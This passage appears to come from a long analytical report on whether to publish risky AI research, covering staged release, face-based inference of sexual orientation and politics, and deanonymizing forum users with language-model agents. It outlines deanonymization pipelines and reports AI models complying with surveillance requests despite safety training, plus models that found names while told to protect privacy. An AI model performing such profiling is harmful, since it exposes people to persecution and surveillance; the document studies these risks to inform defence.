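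Staged release assumes that a model does little harm while its developer holds it back. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use also produces findings that raise their own publication questions, such as the cryptographic weaknesses researchers found while testing unreleased models.

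A company that keeps a model internal with no release date is withholding it, not staging its release. The company may still profit from the model. Mills, for example, describes a proposal for the leading companies to keep the strongest models internal and sell outsiders products built with them.

### Does staging favour large firms?

The first members of Project Glasswing included some of the world's richest companies. Crootof warned in 2019 that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones and could concentrate control of the technology. She also described a "pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a danger to justify keeping something valuable to itself. Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of the objection, writing that private sharing should not unduly harm researchers with little computing power and that companies should avoid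 conflicts of interest when they share models.

Anthropic's choice of partners has a practical defence. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations that joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. When such an organisation repairs its software, its users benefit without needing access to the model. Anthropic also pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations at the start, and in October it began offering open-source projects free scans. Protecting users is a good reason to let Apple examine its own code, but a weaker reason to give an early advantage to partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with smaller security firms.

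Shevlane questions whether open release would distribute power any better. Open release lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Many tools also help people who already have power. Making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power of arrest, and an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. A classifier of sexual orientation would likewise be more useful to a police force with millions of photographs than to the people in them. A developer that controls access to the classifier can refuse to let the police use it.

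A company that controls access to its model can also make the wrong choice, or choose whatever earns it the most money. Shevlane therefore wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets a model early. Such a board could give access to smaller organisations that a company would overlook, and it would let auditors publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Anthropic has so far expanded access to Mythos under its own programmes, in consultation with the US government.

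## Do faces reveal private traits?

A warning about face-reading software is worth publishing only if the danger it describes is real. The dispute over Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's classifier mixes three claims. Good evidence supports the claim that the photographs people post contain enough clues for a model to guess sexual orientation better than chance. The claim that sexual orientation, or something that influences it, also shapes the face is unproven. The studies did not test the third claim, that a government or a blackmailer could run such a model on ordinary people and learn who is gay.

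### How the classifier worked

Wang and Kosinski took public profiles from an American dating website and used what people said about themselves as labels. Dawei Wang, a different researcher who later repeated the study, describes their procedure in the dissertation *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). Wang and Kosinski kept white adults aged 18 to 40 and discarded pictures in which the face was small, partly hidden or turned away. They also removed some users at random so that the gay and straight groups matched in size and age. That left 35,326 images of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women.

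Wang and Kosinski cropped each picture closely around the face and passed it to VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise individuals from 2.6 million photographs. The network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which they compressed to 500. They then fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the Facebook Likes study, to distinguish gay from straight people using those numbers, but never trained the network itself on sexual orientation. To test the formula, they split the people into 20 groups and predicted the orientation of the people in each group with a version fitted on the other 19.

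With one photograph per person, the model had an AUC of 81% for men, meaning that it gave the gay man the higher score in 81% of pairs of one gay and one straight man. Its AUC for women was 71%. With five photographs per person, the AUCs were 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges who saw the same kind of photographs had AUCs of 61% for men and 54% for women.

The paper's boldest claim is that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive and interpret. The claim rests on the model having outperformed human judges. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, objects that the comparison was unfair because the model had learned from thousands of labelled faces, while the judges had no practice. People can see a beard or a baseball cap, but they are bad at judging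 how much each clue should change their guess. The case study compares this to blackjack, where a trained program would beat novices by betting better, even though both can see the same things on the cards.

### The example of 1,000 men

Kosinski and Wang explain the accuracy figures with an imaginary group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The model, with an AUC of 0.91, ranks the men by how likely each is to be gay, and its user decides how many men from the top of the list to classify as gay. Among the top 100 men, 47 are gay, so precision is 47%. Those 47 are two-thirds of the 70 gay men, so recall is 67%. A random sample of 100 men would include about seven gay men.

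The base rate of 7% is uncertain. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell report a survey of 8,000 Americans in which about 6% called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, but only about 4% were attracted exclusively to their own sex. The rate would be even lower for a police force looking for gay men who hide their orientation, because it would not need a classifier to find those who are open about it.

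The table shows what happens to precision if the base rate falls while the model's cut-off score and error rates stay the same.

| Cut-off in the original example | Gay men found | Recall | Precision if 7% are gay | If 4% are gay | If 1% are gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 men | 47 | 67% | 47% | 33% | 11% |
| Top 30 men | 23 | 33% | 77% | 65% | 31% |
| Top 10 men | 9 | 13% | 90% | 83% | 55% |

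At the top-100 cut-off, the model wrongly flags 53 of the 930 straight men, or 5.7%. If only 10 men in 1,000 were gay, it would flag about seven of them and 56 straight men. The bottom row is a rough estimate because it depends on a single mistake.

Some critics said that calling everyone straight would beat the classifier, since it would be right about 930 of the 1,000 men. The top-100 cut-off labels 924 correctly, so the critics are right about overall accuracy. But calling everyone straight identifies no gay men, while the model identifies 47. Kosinski and Wang reply that overall accuracy is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other, and that users care about precision and recall.

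The example also assumes five photographs of each man. Someone with only an identity card photograph would have to rely on the weaker single-image result.

### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

Wang and Kosinski accepted that grooming helped the model, but they thought the shape of the face mattered too. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. In composite pictures, the gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. The researchers linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual exposure to male hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and facial development.

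The composites exaggerate the differences, as Calling Bullshit points out, because Wang and Kosinski built them from the faces that the model rated most and least likely to be gay. The study was also a weak test of the hormone theory, because if the faces had not differed, the theory's supporters could have said that the hormones mainly affect behaviour. The paper claimed "strong support" for the theory, but Kosinski and Wang also cite the theory as a reason to trust the classifier, which is close to circular.

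Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist, offered the simpler explanation that the model was responding to how people present themselves. Their survey asked 77 yes-or-no questions about things like makeup, glasses and beards. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, who are common on dating sites, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

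They then tried to guess women's orientation from the answers alone. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the face model's 71%. The face model did better on men than on women, but they gave no equivalent survey figure for men. Self-presentation could therefore account for the result in women, though the survey cannot establish which clues the model used.

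Camera angle might explain the apparent differences in bone structure. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, which matches how the straight men's composite differed from the gay men's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high.

VGG-Face does not completely ignore facial expression. A researcher in New Zealand used the network's output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones and was right 92% of the time. Wang and Kosinski had argued that the network should ignore angle, lighting and expression because it learned to recognise the same person in different pictures.

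Kosinski and Wang also point out that their classifier worked about as well on Facebook photographs, but people choose those too. In one early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, human judges identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves and 52% from pictures their friends had posted. Other psychologists dispute that people's accuracy depends on the choice of photograph. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* counts roughly 22 articles in which people judged orientation from faces better than chance.

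### Two replications and a disputed reanalysis

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. The AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. Leuner then shrank each photograph to five by five pixels, too coarse to show a jaw or a nose, and the AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

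The colour or brightness of the pictures evidently differed between the groups. Leuner suggests that makeup, studio lighting or the way different websites compress images could explain the difference. If gay and straight users came from different sites in different proportions, the model may partly have learned to recognise the site. The same kind of flaw undermined the criminality studies.

Other tests in the thesis count against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. When Leuner made facial hair equally common among the gay and straight men, the AUC hardly changed, and the same was true of glasses. No single head angle was strongly related to orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves twice, changing their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to suit gay or straight stereotypes. Leuner's models gave each person the same label both times,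 but that test used only six photographs. Also, when only one clue is removed at a time, the model can still use the others.

The outline of the face was among the most useful features in Wang and Kosinski's study but among the least useful in Leuner's. If a fixed biological difference in the jaw drove the predictions, the results should have been more similar. However, the samples differed in age, ethnicity and nationality, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

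Dawei Wang tested the background directly, using more than 31,000 photographs from an American dating site. He covered the centre of every picture with progressively larger rectangles. The model beat chance for both sexes even when only a thin border remained, 3.3% of the image. It also beat chance when he averaged the whole picture into one pixel. Accuracy was low at these extremes, but neither a border nor a single pixel contains any information about the shape of a face.

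Wang and Kosinski noticed that straight men's faces looked darker than gay men's and suggested that testosterone might affect skin colour. Dawei Wang found that the backgrounds in straight men's pictures were also darker in his sample, by a similar amount, so the likely cause is the lighting or the place where people took their pictures.

| What the model or judge used | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
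| Wang and Kosinski: one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski: human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner: one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner: one photograph reduced to 25 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang: each person's photographs, averaged | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang: 12 measures such as smiling, glasses and head angle | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Both studies replicated the finding that a model can predict orientation from dating photographs, though with noticeably lower accuracy for men. Kosinski and Wang call both successful replications, but neither study confirmed the biological explanation. Leuner does not reach a conclusion about the cause, and Dawei Wang concludes that dating photographs are unsuitable for answering questions about facial structure.

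A question about the original data also remains unresolved. In the blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Gelman published a complaint from an anonymous psychologist whose collaborator had reanalysed the files that Wang and Kosinski shared. The collaborator could not reproduce the number of people in the published table, and obtained AUCs below 0.57 after reshuffling the records. Gelman wrote that he had not run the code and did not know the full story.

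The shared files contain a little added noise to protect anonymity, but according to their notes, this should change the results only minimally. An error in the reanalysis, such as matching faces to the wrong labels, could also produce a result so close to chance. The complaint is a reason for an independent check of the original figures, but it does not affect the two replications, which used other photographs.

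### Political views

Kosinski (2021) next applied the method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, using photographs of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative from the largest group, American dating site users, the model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time. People manage about 55% in similar tasks. Older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative in the United States, so Kosinski also tested pairs matched on age, gender and ethnicity, and accuracy fell only to about 69%.

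Kosinski measured some of the clues that people can control. Head angle gave 58% accuracy, facial expression 57%, and facial hair or glasses barely more than chance. Together they gave 59%, so the model was also using something else. He acknowledged that such clues, if measured better, might explain the whole effect, and that the result did not prove that liberals and conservatives have innately different faces. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a study by other researchers, notes that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photograph led a model to classify someone as left-wing or right-wing.

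In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) photographed 591 people in a laboratory. The participants, recruited at a private American university, wore identical black T-shirts, removed jewellery and makeup, shaved off facial hair and pulled back their hair. They sat at a fixed distance from the camera and relaxed their faces. The researchers measured political views on a scale and removed the part of the scores that age, gender and ethnicity could predict.

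The model's predictions correlated with what remained at 0.22. This is the best evidence that faces themselves carry some information about a private trait, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's views, and the model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than if it had guessed the average for everyone. The same researchers equate telling apart 72% of pairs with a correlation of 0.38. By that conversion, 0.22 corresponds to about 62% of pairs. Part of the drop from the 2021 study may be because the model had far fewer faces to learn from.

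Kosinski and colleagues then tried the laboratory model on official photographs of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. The correlation between predicted and actual political orientation was 0.13, equivalent to judging about 57% of pairs correctly, and only 0.08 in Britain. They consider it remarkable that the model worked at all on such different pictures. But they also note that liberal and conservative voters may prefer different kinds of face, so the differences between politicians may not exist among voters.

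The comparison with human judges is less impressive than it first appears. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.21 for people, almost the same as the model's, but that figure is for the average judgement of 11 people on the 145 photographs that had enough ratings. A single person's guess correlated at 0.02, no better than chance. With 13 judges and 59 photographs, the correlation fell back to 0.02, so the 0.21 peak may be partly due to luck.

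The laboratory photographs ruled out most of the explanations that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had raised, though participants could still differ in tan or in how they shaped their eyebrows. Ancestry is harder to exclude because Kosinski and colleagues recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and families from different parts of Europe may differ in both looks and politics. The most visible difference the researchers found was that conservatives had slightly larger lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14. Even if the link between faces and politics is real, it does not show that political views have a biological origin. The researchers list several possible explanations, including diet, wealth and how other people treat someone with a large jaw.

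No study described here has tested sexual orientation in this way. Until someone does, the political result makes it plausible that faces carry some information about orientation, but gives no reason to think this information accounts for much of the original 81%.

### Personality and pay

Research on faces has since moved towards hiring. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used an existing model to estimate the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. They call these estimates the "Photo Big 5" and report that they predict the rank of a graduate's school, pay and career progress about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does.

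A model could predict pay from faces without measuring personality. Employers may simply favour certain faces, in which case the model has learned their preferences. Guenzel and colleagues also found that people tend to enter occupations where their estimated traits are valued, and earn more when the two match. This fits better with their view that the model measures personality, but stereotypes could also produce it if recruiters steer confident-looking people into sales. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?* reports that two of the researchers considered several possible links, including genes, hormones, how others perceive a face and how people present themselves in photographs.

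The cause matters to an employer. If the score reflects past favouritism, a company that hires by it will repeat that favouritism while believing it is measuring character. If much of the signal comes from how people present themselves, applicants can change their scores with a new photograph. That would weaken the claim on the project's web page, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, that the measure is less prone to manipulation than a questionnaire.

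The researchers' advice has changed. In February 2025, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted an abstract that called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", while noting ethical concerns. The 2026 abstract drops that recommendation and warns about the measure's "growing use in industry screening". Critics object to the underlying model. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, a summary of press coverage, the model comes from a 2020 paper that appears on a list of about two dozen papers described as "ML-laundered".

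Earlier attempts to read character from faces are a reason for caution. Hundreds of studies treated the ratio of a face's width to its height as a sign of male aggression and dominance. Petrova (2026) reports in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* that a new evaluation found no difference in the ratio between men and women, which casts doubt on the idea that it signals masculinity. Kosinski and colleagues found no link between the same ratio and political views.

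A more modest approach is to predict what people will think of a face. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) describes a model of "apparent personality" meant to help robots and other machines in first encounters. The paper states that the predictions reflect impressions, not real character, and that nobody should use them for high-stakes decisions. An employer could ignore that advice, but the paper gives no reason to do so.

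### From test photographs to a real population

All the orientation studies tested their models on people who had stated their orientation on a dating site. Someone who hides their orientation may dress, pose and choose pictures differently. Wang and Kosinski also left out bisexual people. They think similar results are likely for people who are not white, but they did not test this.

The political study simplified the population even more. Kosinski excluded about half the users in the original dating sample, who described themselves as centrist, undecided or something else. A campaign that ran the model on every voter would also get scores for people like them, and the 72% figure does not indicate what those scores would mean.

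Kosinski argues that the cause of the signal matters little for privacy, because people cannot constantly control their expression and pose, and a model could use other clues if they did. That argument is persuasive for someone whose pictures are already online, but the cause does affect whether a tool would work elsewhere. A model that had learned the effect of hormones on bone might work in any country. A model that had learned the habits of American dating site users could fail in places where gay men take care to look like everyone else, and those are the places where exposure is most dangerous. Kosinski's political models lost only a few points when he moved them between countries, but he tested them only in the United States, Canada and Britain.

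The cause also affects what a warning should advise. Dawei Wang found that blurring or covering the face in posted pictures does not fully protect people, because the background and lighting also carry information. He concludes that governments and companies should be responsible for protecting privacy, since the alternative is for people to post fewer pictures of themselves.

None of this sets an upper limit on accuracy. As Kosinski says, a determined user could add more photographs, sharper images, clothing and hairstyles, and train a network for the purpose. They could also use data other than faces. The Facebook Likes model distinguished gay men from straight men more accurately than the face model did with one photograph.

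### Why a weak tool can still endanger people

An inaccurate tool can still be useful to someone who does not mind making mistakes. Suppose a police force scans a million men, 7% of them gay, and flags the 10% rated most likely to be gay. With the accuracy in Kosinski and Wang's example, it would flag 47,000 gay men and 53,000 straight men. A court should never convict anyone on such evidence, but the police could use the list to decide whose phones to search, and the false alarms would not protect the gay men on it.

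Kosinski and Wang compare the classifier's accuracy to that of mammograms, which is about 85%. After a worrying mammogram, a doctor orders further tests that can show the patient does not have cancer, but no test can clear a man whom the police wrongly suspect of being gay. Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts could carry the death penalty at the time of the thesis.

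Alexander Todorov, the Princeton psychologist who helped write the critique, argued elsewhere that these models only reveal what people can already guess. Leuner replies that even a machine no better than a person can judge far more faces, without stopping. Todorov also feared that merely discussing such tools could encourage repressive governments to try them. Leuner adds that the mere idea of such tools can frighten the people these governments target, whether or not the tools work.

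The doubts about what the classifier detects change what an honest warning would say. There is good evidence that people's photographs reveal more than they think, but not that a person's face shows whether they are gay.

People no longer need to build a classifier to judge faces with AI. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports a study in which widely used chatbots relied on arbitrary features to judge whether someone was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. A biased recruiter affects the applicants to one company, but if many companies screen photographs with the same model, a person whose face it scores badly could be rejected for job after job without learning why.

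## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

A published warning about what models can infer from faces or forum posts also reaches people who want to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with harmful uses will make people less safe "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

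The question of whether publication helps attackers or defenders more covers only deliberate misuse and efforts to prevent it. Open research has other benefits, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What each side gains

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway, perhaps by discovering it themselves or learning it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession", and they warn against looking only at the most capable misusers, such as states.

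To use a published paper, an attacker must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, such as data, money or equipment. Even defensive research can help attackers, since a description of a detector can show them how to avoid it.

The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Each further stage of release widens the range to include less capable people, and an original idea can help even experts if they would not have thought of it.

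Defenders may also already know about the danger, especially if they are large technology companies with many AI researchers. If they don't, the value of warning them depends on how many more people then work on the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how much that defence costs to spread.

| Question | Typical software flaw | Guessing a trait from a face | Naming the author of anonymous posts |
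|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find the method alone? | Often | Yes, if they know computer vision | Yes, if they can program with language models |
| What must they add? | Little, if the paper includes a working attack | Thousands of labelled photographs | Access to a model and the target's posts |
| Is there a defence? | A patch, often within weeks | People can post fewer photographs but cannot change their faces | Little for old posts; partial for text not yet released |
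| Who must act? | The vendor, then users who install the update | Each person, or lawmakers | Each user, platform or publisher of data |

### Why a patch matters so much

Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because a patch can remove the flaw completely and reach most users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less. Both are reasons to publish, at least after coordinated disclosure has given the vendor time to prepare.

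AI researchers borrowed this reasoning during the GPT-2 dispute. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, cited computer security when he defended publishing his team's text generator in full. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who replicated GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking many months. The short delay makes sense for software because a month is often long enough to write a patch, but nobody could make readers less willing to believe fluent text that quickly.

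A flaw in a physical object can be much harder to fix than one in software. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such flaws quiet, called him irresponsible.

Attackers often use AI to exploit habits that people have good reasons to keep, such as recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a successful attack in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone.

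Trait inference usually raises the same difficulty, since people can't change their faces or withdraw old posts that others have copied. People also join forums to talk about their jobs, illnesses and home towns, so leaving out every revealing detail would remove much of their reason to take part. Detection helps little because someone who pastes public posts into a model leaves almost no trace that the victim could notice.

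Exceptions occur when one organisation controls the data or the model, as with Facebook's Likes and hospitals' diagnostic software, because a single decision can then protect many people.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another team would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what difference their own paper makes.

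The rule addresses a real problem. Suppose five teams can each build a dangerous tool, and each would prefer that nobody published it. If every team assumes that another will publish, all five may publish anyway.

The rule works less well when some teams that could publish do not care what the field thinks. If four teams withhold the tool and the fifth sells it, the four have protected nobody and may have left defenders uninformed. A team with good evidence that another will release the tool anyway should take that into account.

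Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to existing literature. This goes too far, because withholding a paper cannot undo earlier publications, whereas predicting that others will publish can help make that happen. Their rule also still allows researchers to argue that attackers could discover the method independently.

Work on deanonymization offers some evidence that one team's decision to withhold tools influences the next team's. In January 2026, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University published an outline of an attack but withheld the tools. A month later, Lermen and colleagues cited Li's example when they withheld their own agent. But the second paper described a more powerful attack than the first, so withholding tools did not stop the published methods from improving.

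### From film ratings to forum posts

In 2006 Netflix released anonymous film ratings by 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber could find that person's record. The researchers compared the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, identified the records of known users, and uncovered their apparent political preferences. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

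Cancelling the contest protected future subscribers but not those whose records people had already downloaded. The attack also needed tables of data that a program could compare directly, so forum posts, which a person had to read, remained safer.

Language models removed much of that protection. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used them to infer traits from forum posts, and the models' safety training did not prevent it. The researchers did not take the further step of naming the writers. They also warned that chatbots could draw out personal details with harmless-looking questions.

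Lermen and colleagues took that further step, first with the web-searching agent that named 226 of 338 Hacker News users. They then built a separate system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Models summarised what each account revealed, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and stronger models selected the most likely match and gave it a confidence rating.

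An attacker can make such a system more precise by accepting only its most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. The table shows how many of the LinkedIn users each method found when 99% of its accepted matches had to be right.

| Method | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|
| The Netflix approach, adapted to employers, cities, schools and skills | 0.1% |
| Similarity search on summaries written by a model | 4.4% |
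| The same search, with models comparing the candidates | 45.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having models weigh the evidence for each candidate. People who revealed more were also easier to find. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit activity into two artificial accounts, then tried to link them. At 90% precision, they could link the accounts of 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

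### What the test data leave uncertain

Researchers can check a match only if they can verify the person's identity, so the LinkedIn test, like the agent's, used people who had openly linked their accounts. Lermen and colleagues removed the links and other direct identifiers, but acknowledge that these profiles are still much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

The results also varied between groups. The agent correctly identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, at 72% precision, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice there, at 90% precision. Many of the career posts discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or project.

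The 45.1% recall figure is less certain than it looks. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones alongside them. A few more errors could force the attacker to require greater confidence and accept far fewer matches. In a separate test of how the method performs as the number of candidates grows, Lermen and colleagues reported 33.0% recall at the same precision, again with about 89,000 candidates. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

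Every LinkedIn user in the test had a matching Hacker News account, but many real targets would have none, which would lower the precision. Splitting Reddit accounts in two avoids some of the bias towards open users, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than someone's official and secret accounts.

Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues found that results improved when models used more reasoning, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain them. It makes little difference to the victim whether a model inferred the name or had memorized it.

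### Li's notice to Anthropic

The clearest test of how a defender responds began on 4 December 2025, when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. A model with web search matched six of these to specific publications. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

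The scientists risked more than their privacy, because some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Others had described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, with examples that the company could check. Li suggested that it take down or hide the interviews, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified how the dataset's web page described the consent, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

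Under the framework, this should have been an easy case for defenders. One company controlled the official copy, heard about the danger within a day, and could easily have removed the file. Removing it would have made new attacks harder, even though existing copies would have remained. Anthropic's reply relies on consent, but in its script for interviews with the general workforce, it had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected more than a courtesy.

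Lermen and colleagues later tried their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had correctly identified nine. In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li reported 43 verified matches across all 1,250 interviews and said that they too had notified Anthropic.

### What the researchers kept back

Lermen and colleagues withheld the web-searching agent and its prompts, but they published the prompts for another experiment, which linked the two halves of split Reddit accounts. They therefore released more of the method than their general policy suggests.

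The researchers give two main reasons for publishing: any moderately skilled attacker could already do the same with commercial models, and a warning is more useful while the attack still takes some effort. In a blog post about the paper, they acknowledge "some risk of accelerating misuse". They withheld the code because releasing it would make attacks on truly anonymous accounts trivial.

These positions are more compatible than they may seem. If skilled attackers can already build the tool, describing it helps them little. Releasing a finished program would mainly help less skilled people, who form the lower part of the Goldilocks zone. Printing the prompts is harder to justify by this reasoning, because copying a prompt takes no skill, although an attacker would still need to collect the data and build the rest of the system.

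Researchers in this field have long withheld attack code. Lermen and colleagues cite the Netflix study as an example, but their own work also shows the limits of the practice. As experts, they were able to build their comparison method by adapting the Netflix attack from its published description, without the original code.

Newer results follow the same pattern. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a known person and compiles a dossier from public sources. It matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The test cost $16 with the agent and nearly $300 with the investigators, according to a Chinese news article, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). One volunteer learned that the agent had found evidence of an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.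 Of the 89 volunteers who read their full dossiers, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. The researchers did not release the agent.

### The cost to other researchers

Withholding tools and data makes results harder to check. Nobody outside the team can rerun the Hacker News test or see whether the researchers removed every obvious clue from the profiles, and one missed username could turn a difficult inference into a simple search.

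The interview studies are harder still to compare, because nobody has published a list of the participants' real names. Li found six matches and Lermen and colleagues found nine, but each team checked its own matches. Wen and Li counted 43 verified matches in the full set, while their earlier study with a colleague counted 53 interviews that pointed to a specific person or a small group.

Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit. Because they know the right answer in each case, they can measure mistakes as well as successes. They have not released the interviews or the names, because the interviews attribute invented statements to real people and could be misused. They are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled access, allowing fair comparisons between models without handing out a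 list of targets.

Other teams can also check the general finding by building their own attacks. Several have done so with different data and models, and all found that language models can link supposedly anonymous text to real people. These results are good evidence that the danger exists, but they do not confirm any one team's accuracy figures.

### What attackers could already do

The researchers' main defence of publication depends on attackers already having the ability. There is good evidence that states and surveillance companies already have it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user fed batches of about 25 social media posts to its model, Claude, and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic linked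 the work to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor. Journalists had described a similar product in February 2023, eight months before Staab and colleagues published their study.

Other users worked more directly for governments. One Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, and another built software to unmask users of a messaging service. In China, a single office used Claude to produce dossiers on religious leaders, work that had once required several teams of analysts.

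These cases show that capable groups did not need an academic paper to think of profiling people. They are weaker evidence about deanonymization from writing alone, because many of the targets were already known by name or the attackers used other technical means. They also provide little evidence about people like a jealous former partner or a small-time blackmailer, who could use a commercial chatbot but may not know what to ask or may give up after a refusal. A published tool could make the most difference to these people.

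### How defenders have responded

Within weeks of the paper's publication, the security specialist Bruce Schneier passed its warning on to his readers in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026). Lermen and colleagues had asked platforms to limit bulk access to users' posts and to detect automated copying. There is no clear public evidence that Reddit, Hacker News or LinkedIn has changed its rules because of the paper. Such changes would make it more expensive to scan a whole site, but would do less to protect one person whose posts an attacker can read by hand.

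Model providers have done more, though mostly in response to misuse they found themselves. Anthropic banned the accounts in its surveillance cases and added ways to detect similar activity. It also acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly", and that Claude had complied with requests from one Chinese operation over many sessions. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect the finished system.

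Providers have no control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Wen and Li's tests, the five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the artificial interviews, and two of the five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% even without searching the web. Instructing models to protect privacy reduced the average success rate on a sample of easier cases from 75% to 22%. But when the models withheld a name, they had often already found it, so the operator might be able to recover it from the search records.

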